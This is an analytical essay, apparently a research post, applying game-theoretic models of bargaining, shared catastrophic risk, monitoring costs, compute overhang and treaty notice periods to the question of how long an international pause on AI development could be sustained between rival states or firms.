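It might be possible to make sanctions three times as harsh, but probably not 25 times. If B is certain to win, it can ignore any penalty that would come afterwards.

Patience usually makes cooperation easier, but it helps less here because a decisive advantage also lasts. At d = 0.9, a prize of 20 is worth about 2.2 in every later period. If B still gets 2.2 per period but becomes extremely patient, the cutoff rises only to about 31%. Doubt about the agreement lowers the cutoff by much more than patience raises it. If each period is a year and B sees a 6% yearly chance that the agreement will collapse anyway, d falls to about 0.85 and the cutoff to about 2%.

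While p is above the cutoff, the commitment has to block early defection, because the threat of later punishment won't deter it. Once p falls below the cutoff, ordinary punishment is enough, as it was after the minimum term in the earlier formula. A faster takeoff would raise p, but nobody knows by how much.

### When a promise to share isn't enough

The side about to win could also try to buy off the side about to lose. In *The Inefficient Use of Power*, Robert Powell (2004) explains why this can fail and finds the same failure behind coups, civil wars and preventive wars.

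Two states divide a benefit worth 1 in each period. Either can use force to lock in what it expects to win, but force destroys some of the total. Neither can bind itself to a future division. Suppose B is growing stronger. A could attack now, while it still has the advantage, and B would like to offer it enough to prevent that. B can credibly offer at most all of today's benefit, plus whatever remains tomorrow after B takes as much as it could then win by force. A won't believe a more generous promise, because B would have no reason to keep it.

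Let W be the value of all present and future benefits, and let M_A(t) and M_B(t) be what each state could lock in by force at time t. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) shows that peaceful bargaining fails when

d M_B(t + 1) − M_B(t) > W − [M_A(t) + M_B(t)].

The left side measures how fast B's power is growing. The right side is what the two states save by not fighting.

With d = 0.9, W is 10. Suppose A could lock in 5 today and B could lock in 3, so fighting would destroy the other 2. If B will be able to lock in 6 next period, it can offer A at most 1 now and 0.9 × (10 − 6) = 3.6 later, for a total of 4.6. A can get 5 by attacking, so it attacks, even though many peaceful divisions of the 10 would leave both better off. If B could lock in only 5 next period, it could offer 1 + 0.9 × (10 − 5) = 5.5, and A would accept.

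Patience doesn't remove this problem. When the same situation repeats indefinitely, sufficiently patient players always have some outcome available that is better than wasteful conflict, but when power shifts this fast, every equilibrium involves waste. Powell finds that between very patient states, A attacks when s(1 − k) > k, where k is the fraction of the benefits that fighting destroys and s is the coming rise in B's chance of winning a war. If fighting destroys a tenth of the benefits, a rise of just over 11 percentage points is enough for A to attack, but if it destroys half, no rise is large enough.

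A state is much more likely to use force against a rival's AI project if it would lose little by doing so. Nuclear war would destroy so much that the condition for using force could hardly ever be met, while a state might lose little by sabotaging a data centre. But sabotage may only delay a rival, and the formula assumes that force decides the race permanently.

A first-mover advantage creates the same problem even if neither side's strength is changing, because a state that holds back gives its rival the chance to strike. Each month that one state keeps an AI agreement, its rival has another month to defect first.

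Powell acknowledges in a later chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, that the condition requires a very large shift in power, perhaps suspiciously large. States can usually offset a rival's growth by spending more on arms. Whether they would have time to do so with AI depends on takeoff speed.

### Does greater danger make rivals more careful?

In Powell's model, states face danger only from each other. Several recent models add a disaster that would hit both sides, and their results differ on whether the risk of it restrains them.

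*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two identical states that can each deploy AI able to do everything humans can. The game runs in continuous time and ends as soon as one state deploys, so the other cannot respond. Each state knows what both stand to gain or lose, and the model doesn't include monitoring. More time for safety research makes a good outcome more likely. If the AI is misaligned, both states suffer equally.

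Suppose two states, A and B, are racing to deploy an AI system. A safe deployment is worth 100 to whichever goes first and nothing to the other. Deploying costs 10, the chance of safety is 50%, and a catastrophe would cost each state 300. A expects −110 if it goes first (50 − 150 − 10) and −150 if B does, so it prefers to go first by a margin of 40. If a catastrophe would cost each state 3,000 instead, A expects −1,460 if it goes first and −1,500 if B does. The margin is still 40, because A bears the same expected cost of catastrophe whichever state deploys. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which states deploy despite expecting to lose by it, and shows that the region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

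Firms behave very differently in the model that economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh present in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026). Two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed, and each sees the other's progress immediately. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. AI poses no danger while it stays within what safety research can handle, but once the leading firm goes further, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any time.

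In one illustration, each firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits by 20% a year, and its rival's progress at full speed lowers them by 10%. The firms discount future profits at 30% a year, and safety research moves at half their top speed. If outrunning safety research carries a constant yearly risk below 5%, racing is so profitable that the firms can't sustain a safe pace. Between 5% and 10%, they may settle into either racing or keeping a safe pace. Above 10%, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, but keeping a safe pace still is. A greater danger therefore makes restraint easier to sustain, the opposite of Tan's result.

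The disagreement comes mainly from different assumptions about what happens if a player holds back. Tan assumes that if A doesn't deploy, B will, with the same chance of catastrophe, so A's restraint doesn't lower the risk. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, one firm's restraint can be part of a pattern in which both hold back, which removes the danger. Tan contrasts the suicide region with a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which states choose whether to race before the race begins. In that model, cooperation is stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first.

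The firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* also cannot gain a decisive advantage. A firm that breaks away earns more for a while, but its rival can always start racing in reply. This amounts to setting p to zero in the punishment condition. Fudenberg and Koh show that for risks in the middle range, the threat of racing forever after any breach can sustain pacing whenever both firms prefer pacing to racing. Their result is good evidence that punishment could restrain companies competing for customers, but much weaker evidence that it could restrain governments that think the winner will dominate everyone else.

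### How soon the other side must find out

AI companies often use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not know how far they have got. When Fudenberg and Koh hide each firm's progress until it deploys its model, a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Applying their formula to the illustration above gives the longest delay at which pacing can survive:

| Yearly risk once AI outruns safety | Longest delay that still allows pacing |
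|---|---|
| Below 5% | Pacing fails at any delay |
| 6% | 0.9 years |
| 7.5% | 2.7 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
| 10% or more | Any delay |

The number of years depends on invented profit figures, but the pattern is informative. When the danger is barely great enough to make pacing worthwhile, inspection has to be fast. With any delay, racing also remains an equilibrium, however great the danger.

Firms need to see each other's restraint as well as cheating. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that advance at a fixed speed until they stop for good. Pushing the most advanced technology further risks a disaster that would end all profits, and the risk disappears once both firms have stopped. If each sees the other stop immediately, neither goes past the point where going further would not be worth the risk even if its rival had stopped. Competition still takes them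 too far. In one numerical example, the firms stop at a technology level of about 1.0 when they split the market equally regardless of whose technology is better, but the leader reaches between 1.9 and 3.5 when better technology wins a larger share.

Suppose the news that a firm has stopped takes a random length of time to reach its rival. The firm that stops first makes no progress while its rival keeps improving, and the danger continues until the rival finds out. If the news is slow enough, one equilibrium is for both firms to continue until disaster strikes. If it is fast enough, both eventually stop, but later than would be best, because each wants to stop second.

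Faster detection can make it harder to end the race, up to a point. When the firms are only moderately confident that their rival is rational, faster detection means they lose less by waiting for proof that the rival has stopped. This can eliminate an equilibrium in which both would have stopped at once, until detection becomes fast enough to restore it.

None of these firms can win outright. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between countries in which nobody can punish a successful breakout. A leader and a follower six months behind agree to pause for 36 months. They pay for monitoring in advance, then each decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to comply or secretly advance. Monitoring may uncover a secret programme at any time. If it does early enough, the other country can restart its own programme and turn the breakout into an ordinary race.

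In Gan's example, a country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it breaks out successfully, 1 if both race, and 0.6 if it keeps waiting while the other advances. If the other country has a probability q of detecting a secret breakout in time and responds by racing, the breakout is worth 3.2 − 2.2q on average, so complying is at least as good once q reaches 32%. At the start of the pause, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. Monitoring that takes 31 months on average to uncover a breach is then adequate, because it has a 32% chance of uncovering one within 12 months. It lowers each country's payoff by 0.86, less than the 1.5 each gains from avoiding a race. As the pause goes on, growing computing power shortens the time available for a response, and after 18.9 months adequate monitoring would lower payoffs by more than either country would accept.

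At that level of monitoring, 68% of secret breakouts would still succeed. Cheating would leave a country worse off on average, but a government that fears for its survival would want a rival's breakout to have a lower chance of success. Limiting that chance to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, which neither country in the example would pay for.

The threat to restart must also be believable. In Gan's basic example, a race has a 40% chance of catastrophe, and the leader does better by restarting than by waiting (1 against 0.6). In a harsher version, a race begun at the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, and the leader would rather let the follower go ahead than add to the danger by restarting. No amount of monitoring can then deter the follower until about six months of safety research have made a race survivable enough that the leader would restart.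 Greater danger can therefore undermine an agreement in Gan's model, although it strengthens one in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. This is because Gan's follower can win control if nobody responds to its breakout, so it may gain from the leader's caution.

### What a commitment that ends would change

Powell's articles are about bargaining in general, not AI pauses, but the inequality suggests that slowing a shift in power could help. Suppose B's 3 rises to 6 and A's 5 falls to 2 in three equal steps instead of one. The left side of the inequality is never more than 0.6, well below the 2 that the states save by not fighting, so the condition no longer rules out peace. A complete freeze followed by the same sudden jump would only postpone the problem, so by this reasoning a temporary commitment should end gradually.

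Tan thinks voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. By contrast, a state with reliable evidence that its rival won't be able to deploy for a long time could be cautious, even in the suicide region. But Tan expects a state to sprint once it sees that its rival is close to deploying, and so also recommends an agreement to share the prize, since neither state gains by going first if they share it equally.

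A temporary commitment might still make that sprint less dangerous, though Tan doesn't calculate this. In the example above, the winner can expect to gain once the chance of safety exceeds 77.5%. Tan assumes that safety research has diminishing returns, so if the first three years brought the chance to 50%, reaching 77.5% would take about three and a half more. The states would still race when the commitment ended. If the losses on both sides are counted, the chance of safety would have to reach 87%, which would take nearly six years beyond the first three.

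In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger depends on how advanced the technology is and doesn't fall with time. The firms can't restart once they have stopped, so the effect of a temporary pause can only be inferred. If nothing else changed, they would end the pause with the same incentives they had when it began. The pause could help if they used it to set up faster monitoring. A binding agreement to stop on the same day could also help, since neither firm would have to stop first.

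In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, time reduces the danger because safety research continues during a pause. A firm that slows down alone may gain nothing from this. In one example, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up and then resumes racing earns slightly less than if it had raced throughout. A joint commitment could help more when the yearly risk is between 5% and 10%. Fudenberg and Koh don't analyse a binding agreement with an end date, but their results imply that the firms could voluntarily keep to the slower pace after such an agreement expired, if each expected the other to. When the risk is below 5%, they would go back to racing.

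The model also gives an estimate of how long such a commitment would have to bind. Suppose the yearly risk is 9% and safety research needs four years to catch up with AI. With the same illustrative profits, two evenly matched firms would be willing to wait only if catching up took about 1.2 years or less. A binding pause would therefore have to cover roughly the first 2.8 years, after which the firms could sustain it themselves. A government would have to impose the pause, because with so long to wait, both firms would expect to earn more by racing, even allowing for the risk of disaster.

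Gan calculates the effect of a finite pause. If both countries race from the start, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. A 24-month pause with continued safety research reduces it to 7%, provided that the first country to finish then ends the danger from the other's programme, for example by stopping it. If the follower instead continues its less careful programme after the leader finishes, the chance is 79% despite the pause.

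## How growing computing power changes the time limit during a pause

The 24-month pause in Gan's model makes catastrophe much less likely only if both countries keep to it for all 24 months. Neither trains better AI in that time, but both go on building data centres, and their computing power doubles every six months. If country B starts cheating in month 19, it has eight times as much computing power as it had in month 1, so its breakout takes less time. The argument for a fixed term depends on the danger window closing while the commitment binds, but growing computing power could make a breakout so quick that the commitment stops holding before its term ends.

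### Unused chips and unused methods

Chips that companies can't use during a pause add to the overhang, which AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* measures in factors of ten of the computing power used for training. A company that owns 100,000 chips but may train on only 1,000 has an overhang of two factors of ten.

A large overhang can cancel out the delay from a pause. Suppose governments pause AI development for three years. If companies then resume at the old rate, superintelligence arrives three years later than it would have without the pause. If the chips that accumulated during the pause let companies catch up within six months, they make three and a half years of progress in half a year, and superintelligence is not delayed. Which of these outcomes would happen is, according to AI Impacts, one of the main open questions about overhang.

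Unused methods can pile up too. Under Plan A, companies may look for new algorithms but must publish them, and an international body decides which are too dangerous to use. In a July 2026 critique for Forethought, Davidson points out that a defector could start using all the banned methods almost at once. Unlike chips, which only the owner of the data centre can use, published methods are available to anyone who has read the papers. An overhang of methods therefore adds possible defectors and speeds each of them up.

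*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* distinguishes overhangs in investment, chip efficiency and software efficiency. In the model, reducing one overhang increases the others. If powerful AI is close, pausing only software progress can greatly raise the top speed of the eventual takeoff, partly because more AI researchers can run on the available chips when it begins.

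Some people used to see hardware overhang as a reason to race. They reasoned that if the best AI always needed nearly all of the world's chips, no breakthrough could suddenly release thousands of copies that think thousands of times faster than people. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls racing for this reason suicidal because researchers are too far from solving alignment. Governments could also avoid an overhang without a race by having companies make fewer chips.

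### From a year to a day

Davidson calculates how much an overhang of chips could speed up a takeoff under Plan A. In this calculation, computing power grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033 and more slowly from 2034. The world has about 100 times as much computing power by the start of 2033 as in 2030, and about 10,000 times as much by 2040. Davidson uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that a tenfold increase in computing power makes a takeoff about five times as fast.

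A hundredfold increase is two tenfold increases, so it makes a takeoff 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast. A 10,000-fold increase is four tenfold increases, so it makes a takeoff 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 times as fast. A takeoff that would have lasted a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and about a day or less in 2040.

The fivefold figure is a forecast. Nobody can measure it until AI does most AI research. One reason it is below ten is that researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate one another's efforts, which Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* calls the "stepping on toes effect". Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so ten times as many chips make it about 3.2 times as fast. The result depends heavily on this number:

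| Speed-up from ten times the computing power | Year-long takeoff with 100 times the computing power | Year-long takeoff with 10,000 times the computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 3.2 times | 5 weeks | 4 days |
| 2 times | 3 months | 3 weeks |

A commenter on Forethought's article objects that some steps take time however many chips a company has, such as an experiment that needs a week to show a result. Suppose such waits make up 5% of a year-long takeoff, or 18 days. If chips speed up everything else 25 times, the takeoff lasts 32 days, instead of the 15 it would last if chips sped up the waits too. If they speed up everything else 625 times, it lasts 19 days instead of 14 hours. The objection is a good reason to doubt the one-day figure, but 19 days is still very short.

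A's response would have to get faster too. The eight months it needed in the opening example would be far too long by 2033, even if ten times the computing power only doubled the speed of research. Davidson thinks even a few days' delay could be fatal, because a defector might finish in that time, or copy its model and methods to a safe place before anyone reached its data centres. In response, Plan A proposes the mutual destruction of computing power.

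### A secret advance against a paused leader

Gan studies a nearer goal than superintelligence, which is for B to overtake A while A's AI stands still. A is six months ahead when both countries stop. If B then resumes in secret, its AI improves at the rate

dF_B/dt = a e^(γt) φ(F_B) + δ(F_A − F_B).

Here F_A is the level of A's best AI, which stays fixed, F_B is the level of B's, and t is the number of months since the pause began. The first term is B's own research:

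- a is the speed of B's research at the start of the pause, for AI at a set reference level.
- γ is the monthly rate at which additional chips increase that speed. Computing power doubles every six months, but quadrupling it only doubles the speed of research, so the speed doubles every year.
- φ(F_B) is the extra speed that B gets from using better AI in its research.

The second term is what B learns from A's more advanced work. This learning closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month, about 10.6% in the example.

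B takes 12 months to make up a six-month lead because it has less left to learn from A as it catches up. At first, 81% of B's progress comes from A's work, but B has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own research, which is slow.

If B starts later in the pause, it has the same distance to cover but more chips, so it needs 8.6 months if it starts after one year and 5.7 months if it starts after two. By then, A's lead looks the same as on the first day, but A has less than half as much time to react.

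Let d be the month in which B starts cheating and T_catch(d) the time it then needs to catch up. Let D be the time A takes to detect the breach, ℓ the time it takes to restart its own programme, and E(d) the time left until the pause ends. A is still ahead when it restarts if

the smaller of D + ℓ and E(d) is less than T_catch(d).

Suppose B starts cheating halfway through a 24-month pause, and A detects it ten months later. Ten months would have been quick enough at the start of the pause, when B needed 12 months to catch up. By the halfway point B needs only 8.6 months, so it overtakes A before A detects the cheating. A fixed standard for inspectors, such as finding every breach within a year, therefore becomes less adequate as the pause goes on.

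E(d) matters because A restarts on the scheduled date whether or not it has noticed anything. In a 36-month pause, B must start by month 31.8 to overtake A in time. If the whole pause lasted less than 12 months, B could not overtake A, even without inspectors.

### When monitoring costs more than it is worth

A and B can pay for more monitoring as the time to react gets shorter. Gan calculates when they would rather race than pay. These are the symbols, with X in place of Gan's own letter for a successful breakout:

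| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| C | What each country gets if both comply, before paying for monitoring | 2.5 |
| X | What a country gets from a successful breakout | 3.2 |
| R | What each country gets from an open race | 1 |
| m | Amount of monitoring, as the average number of times a month it would uncover a secret programme | Chosen by the countries |
| η | What one unit of m costs each country | 27 |
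| w | The response window, which for a breakout by B is T_catch(d) − ℓ | 12 months at the start |

The average delay before monitoring uncovers a breach is 1/m months, and the chance that it fails to do so within the window is e^(−mw). If it succeeds, A restarts and the cheat gets R instead of X. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

e^(−mw) (X − R) ≤ C − R.

Taking logarithms gives m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(X − R)/(C − R)] measures how tempting a breakout is. Halving the window w therefore doubles the monitoring needed. In the example, ξ is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383.

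Neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains by avoiding a race, so ηm can be at most C − R. The countries can meet both conditions only if

w ≥ ηξ/(C − R) = 27 × 0.383/1.5 = 6.9 months.

Gan calls this the critical window. With a shorter one, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth. If A can restart immediately, the figures for a breakout by B are:

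| Month of the pause | Response window | Cost of enough monitoring | What each country has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Both countries get a payoff of 1 from racing, so they would still keep the agreement in month 18 but not in month 24. It holds until month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months. If A needs a month to restart after detecting a breach, the agreement holds only until month 14.8, and if A needs two months, until month 10.9. Each month of delay shortens the agreement by about four months because the window shrinks by only about a week a month.

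These dates imply that the longest safe pause is about 26 months, though Gan doesn't calculate a limit. In a 36-month pause, there is a period from month 18.9 to month 31.8 when monitoring is no longer worthwhile but B still has time to overtake A before the scheduled restart. A pause of about 26 months has no such period, because when monitoring stops being worthwhile, B has less than the 6.9 months it would need to overtake A. This estimate is slightly too long, since B could still gain by narrowing the gap before the restart.

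The payoffs and the price of monitoring are invented, so no government should plan on 26 months. Gan also assumes that B wins something important by overtaking A during the pause. But if B cheats from the first day and A never reacts, A is still the first to build AI better than all human experts, in month 39.6, because it has far more computing power for research after the restart. In this example, cheating therefore wouldn't win B the race, and its breakout is dangerous only if B can use a temporary lead straight away, perhaps to attack A.

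### When the leader cheats

A can cheat too. Whereas B can learn from A while catching up, A has to extend its lead far enough to be decisive, with nobody to learn from. In Gan's main example, this breakout takes 12 months no matter when A starts. But A's computing power also grows, so a later start should make it quicker.

Suppose A needs 12 months if it starts on the first day. The calculation for a breakout that starts in month 12 goes like this:

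1. Call A's research speed on the first day 1. It doubles every year, so it reaches 2 by the end of a breakout that starts that day. When speed grows exponentially, the amount of research done is proportional to the rise in speed, so the breakout takes one unit of research.
2. If A waits until month 12, it starts at a speed of 2. To do the same amount of research, it has to continue until its speed has risen by 1, to 3.
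3. The speed takes 12 × log₂(3/2) = 7.0 months to rise from 2 to 3, so B has 7.0 months to react.
4. Deterring A takes monitoring of 0.383/7.0, or about 0.055. This costs 27 × 0.055, or about 1.47, and leaves each country with 1.03. That is slightly better than racing.

A month later, A would need only 6.7 months. Enough monitoring would then cost 1.55 and leave 0.95, so both countries would rather race. They start to prefer racing at month 12.4, more than six months earlier than in the main example.

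For any month d, if a breakout on the first day takes Δ months, the window is

w = 12 log₂[1 + (2^(Δ/12) − 1) 2^(−d/12)].

Δ is 18 if A's breakout is decisive only once A completes the whole takeoff, which lasts 18 months in the example. A then needs longer than B, so B's shorter window still sets the limit and the agreement holds until month 18.9. The same formula applies to two countries that start with equally good AI and equal computing power. With Δ at 12, their agreement also holds until month 12.4. If a six-month breakout is enough, they can't agree at all, because the window is already below 6.9 months at the start.

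### Why the size of the lead doesn't settle the length

A government might hope to work out a safe term from how far ahead it is. Gan shows why that fails by keeping A's lead at six months and changing how B keeps up:

| Share of B's early progress that comes from A's work | B's own research speed compared with A's | Time for B to catch up at the start | Last month the agreement holds |
|---|---|---|---|
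| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 months | 8.0 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| None | 0.71 | 6.0 months | Never |
| None | 1.00 | 4.4 months | Never |

A rival that relies on copying slows down as it catches up, while one with strong research of its own doesn't and benefits more from extra chips. In the main example, B's own research is as slow as if it had only 1.7% of A's computing power. China is probably much closer to the United States than that. Parrack estimates that a leading American company could do research about 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart, which puts the Chinese company's speed at about 0.53 of the American one. That falls between the third and fourth rows, where an agreement would last under three months or couldn't begin.

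Cheaper monitoring could make up for this. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would fall to about 3.4 months, and even a rival with the same computing power as A could start an agreement. In the main example, the agreement would then hold until the scheduled restart takes over at month 31.8. If monitoring cost twice as much, there would be no agreement.

The time limit also depends on what the countries have at stake. If A expects to win 55% of the control in an open race instead of 50%, B gains less from cooperating, and the agreement holds only until month 10.8. If the agreement also requires B to match A's safety research, and inspectors verify this, compliance becomes safer and therefore more valuable. Gan estimates that this would extend the agreement from month 18.9 to month 25.5.

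The length of the takeoff hardly matters if B's initial catch-up time stays the same. Doubling the takeoff from 18 to 36 months moves the last date only from month 18.9 to month 19.1. The danger of racing has a larger effect, since in the harsher version of the example, where A at first wouldn't dare to restart, the agreement holds only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

### Freezing the chips or freezing the methods

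Gan's limit comes from the growth of computing power, so a government that wants a longer pause could slow that growth. The next table applies Gan's formula for equal rivals to different growth rates, assuming that a breakout begun on the first day takes 12 months at every rate. The last column gives the longest pause in which monitoring stays worth its cost until the scheduled restart makes cheating useless.

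| Computing power doubles every | Last month that monitoring is worth its cost | Longest safe pause |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7.8 | 15 months |
| 6 months | 12.4 | 19 months |
| Year | 21.9 | 29 months |
| 2 years | 41.0 | 4 years |
| Never | No limit | No limit |

These figures hold the payoffs and the price of monitoring fixed, which is less plausible for longer pauses. They still conflict with the argument for a fixed term. In the first illustration of that argument, the commitment had to last 6.6 years before ordinary penalties could deter defection. By the formula here, a pause could last that long only if computing power doubled no faster than about every three and a half years. If computing power grows quickly, there may be no term that outlasts the danger and is still short enough for the parties to keep enforcing.

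Plan A mostly freezes methods and lets computing power grow. In the scenario, computing power doubles about every five months at first, so by this formula monitoring alone would sustain the agreement for less than a year. After 2034 it doubles about every 18 months, but by then the overhang is already huge. Davidson would instead start by freezing the number of chips while software slowly improves.

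Slow improvement in software also shortens breakout, because it brings everyone closer to superintelligence. Gan's equations allow a comparison. In the model, a takeoff that begins on the first day takes 18 months at full speed. Five years later, it would take:

| What governments have allowed for five years | Time a full-speed takeoff would take |
|---|---|
| No better AI, but computing power doubles every six months | 1 month |
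| No better AI and no new chips | 32 months |
| No new chips, but AI has advanced halfway through the takeoff | 8 months |

The figures for frozen chips assume that a defector can't quickly add more. Even with chips frozen, a pause doesn't stay safe indefinitely if software keeps improving, because better AI speeds up research and makes the second half of the takeoff much faster than the first. But governments can decide how much of the remaining time to use up, and they get better AI in return. If chips grow while AI stands still, governments lose that time without getting better AI.

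If finding better algorithms takes ever more computing power, as *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes, a freeze on chips would also slow software progress without extra rules. In the AI Futures Project's discussion of Plan A, one participant estimates that heavy limits on the supply of chips would often gain 15 to 30 years, even if no one tried to stop new algorithms.

Governments would find it harder to freeze methods than chips, factories and chipmaking machines, because physical objects are easier for them to control. A commenter in the same discussion imagines an Indian company that publishes a paper on making its AI smoother to use. The AI also seems slightly cleverer, but the usual tests don't show it, and the paper is too vague for anyone to repeat the work. By the time American regulators raise the matter with their Indian counterparts, European and American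 companies have copied the technique, and nobody wants a diplomatic fight because nothing terrible has happened. The commenter doubts that such regulation could slow progress more than twofold, and expects the companies most willing to bend the rules to pull ahead.

The main counterargument is that better algorithms could strengthen secret projects. The scenario assumes that a secret Chinese project might hide the equivalent of 500,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The world has about 200 million at that point and uses half of them for AI research, so the project would have a two-hundredth of the computing power that the rest of the world devotes to research. But if better methods leaked to the project and made each chip 100 times as useful, the hidden chips could do as much as 50 million could before, half of the original total for research. Limiting such leaks is one of the main reasons the scenario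 allows growth in chips rather than in algorithms.

Davidson accepts that software would leak but suggests partial remedies. Companies could protect their research better and favour methods that work only with very large numbers of chips. They could also tailor their software to the authorised chips, so that it runs badly on anything else. A commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* adds that sudden breakthroughs that need little computing power have been rare. A secret project would also have to replace its chips. One participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion believes that most fail after about five years, which would matter a great deal if nobody was making new ones.

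Freezing chips could also push companies towards AI that is harder to supervise. Companies with plenty of computing power can use very large models that reason in readable text, but if computing power is limited, they may turn to smaller models that reason in *neuralese*, internal signals that people can't read. Davidson considers this a serious drawback. He also thinks people will have to learn to align such models eventually, and could do so with help from weaker AI they already understand. He isn't sure which approach is safer overall.

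A complete halt can have the same problem if it stops AI development but not chipmaking. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's Plan S warns that if factories keep expanding and chips keep getting more efficient for several decades, the takeoff after the halt could be much faster than if there had been no halt. The commenter would reduce the number of chips and factories during the halt and ban research into more efficient chips. Breakout time could then get longer as the halt went on, unless secret research cancelled out the gain. Governments could also end the halt while the world still had little computing power, which would limit the speed of the takeoff.

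## Whether a long notice period can replace a long term

Each length proposed so far depends on a guess about when the danger will pass or how long monitoring will stay worthwhile. A and B could avoid this guess by signing a commitment with no end date. Either could give notice at any time that it would leave or change the rules, but this would take effect only after a fixed delay.

### Cheating and leaving openly

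B can escape such a commitment by cheating or by giving notice. A is safe from both if two conditions hold:

- A secret breach fails if A's response time is shorter than B's breakout time.
- An open exit gives B no surprise gain if the notice period is at least as long as A needs to get ready to resume its own work.

In the opening example, B's breakout took ten months and A's response took eight, so a secret breach failed by two months regardless of the notice period. If breakout took only seven months, B could win by cheating and would have no reason to give notice.

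If B exits openly, A can respond sooner because B has announced its plans. A no longer needs five months to notice the breach, but it still needs three months to decide on a response and make it effective. Three months' notice would therefore be just enough, while 14 days' notice would give B a head start of about two and a half months. At ten times the ordinary pace of progress, that head start would equal about two years of ordinary progress.

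Let L be the notice period, s the time A needs to restart, and b B's breakout time. B's head start is s − L, and B wins before A has restarted only if that is longer than b. Notice longer than s − b therefore keeps the head start from being decisive, and notice of at least s removes it.

The law gives B some reason to leave openly rather than cheat. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, explains that when a state seriously breaches a treaty, the others may stop honouring their obligations to it. When a state leaves by the rules, the treaty gives them no right to punish it, and they may not want to, since they might wish to leave one day themselves. Governments also find it hard to organise sanctions outside the treaty. American law allows trade sanctions against countries that ignore international whaling rules, but the studies Helfer cites found that the United States had never imposed them.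 Light penalties for leaving make cheating less attractive, but they also leave little to restrain B once the notice period ends. MIRI's twelve-month exit provision is meant to fix this by requiring the leaver to disarm.

Once B has given notice, it also has less to lose by cheating, because its cooperation with A is ending anyway. A would have to step up inspections on the day the notice arrived.

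The two conditions also conflict. To defeat a secret breach, A must be free to restart without notice as soon as it finds one. But then A can avoid the notice period by accusing B of cheating. Something like this happened to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The United States, which accused Russia of violations, suspended its obligations on 1 February 2019, and Russia did the same the next day. The American withdrawal took effect only on 2 August, so for six months the treaty was formally in force but neither side treated its limits as binding. An AI agreement could require proof before anyone restarts, but arguing over the proof would delay A's response, and A has only two months to spare.

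### The leader keeps its lead

Suppose both conditions hold. A is seven months ahead when it gives twelve months' notice on 1 January 2033. Both countries stay bound during the notice, and on 1 January 2034 they resume at the same speed. A reaches some dangerous level of AI in January 2035 and B reaches it in August. What happens next depends on how long A needs to turn its lead into a decisive advantage:

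| Time A needs | A would succeed in | B catches up in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | June 2035 | August 2035 | A wins with two months to spare |
| 9 months | October 2035 | August 2035 | B catches up two months before A can win |

With 24 months' notice, every date in the table would be a year later, but the results would be the same. Notice removes the surprise, but the two countries still resume the race from the positions they held when they stopped.

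In the nine-month case, a notice period might largely replace a long term. By leaving, A would exchange a joint stop, worth 3 to each country in the original prisoner's dilemma, for an open race worth 2. Both countries would do better to stay, so neither would need a fixed term to keep it in. In the five-month case, A would want to leave because it can expect close to the 4 it would get by racing alone. B would then have a year's warning of a defeat that it can't lawfully prevent. Powell's work on bargaining suggests that B might attack during that year, because a state that expects to become much weaker may attack while it still can. A longer notice period would also give B more time to sabotage A's data centres or start a secret project.

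Nobody knows whether five months or nine is more accurate. The American lead is about seven months, so a fairly small error in either direction could change the answer.

The agreement could also release the countries at different times. If A gave notice and B could restart h months before A, A's lead would shrink to 7 − h months. In the five-month case, a head start of more than two months would stop A from winning. A head start of more than twelve months would put B over five months ahead, so B could win instead. These figures assume that B advances as fast as A would have. Losing some of its lead would help deter the leader from leaving, but the two governments would have to agree in advance on how large the lead was. Earlier treaties have been simpler. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, as Finke describes it, one country's notice ended the limits for everyone.

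### A notice period as long as the danger

If the leader would win an open race, the notice period has to bind it until it can no longer win. In the opening example, the danger window runs from the start of 2033 to the start of 2037. If A gave notice on the day the window opened, a four-year notice period would cover it. But A could give notice on the day it signed, in January 2030, and the notice period would then have to be seven years, as long as the fixed term it would replace.

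A commitment with a seven-year notice period would also be harder to leave than one with a fixed term, which would end in 2037 whatever anyone did. If neither country had given notice by 2036, one that then wanted to leave would have to wait until 2043, six years after the danger had passed, unless the other agreed to end the commitment sooner.

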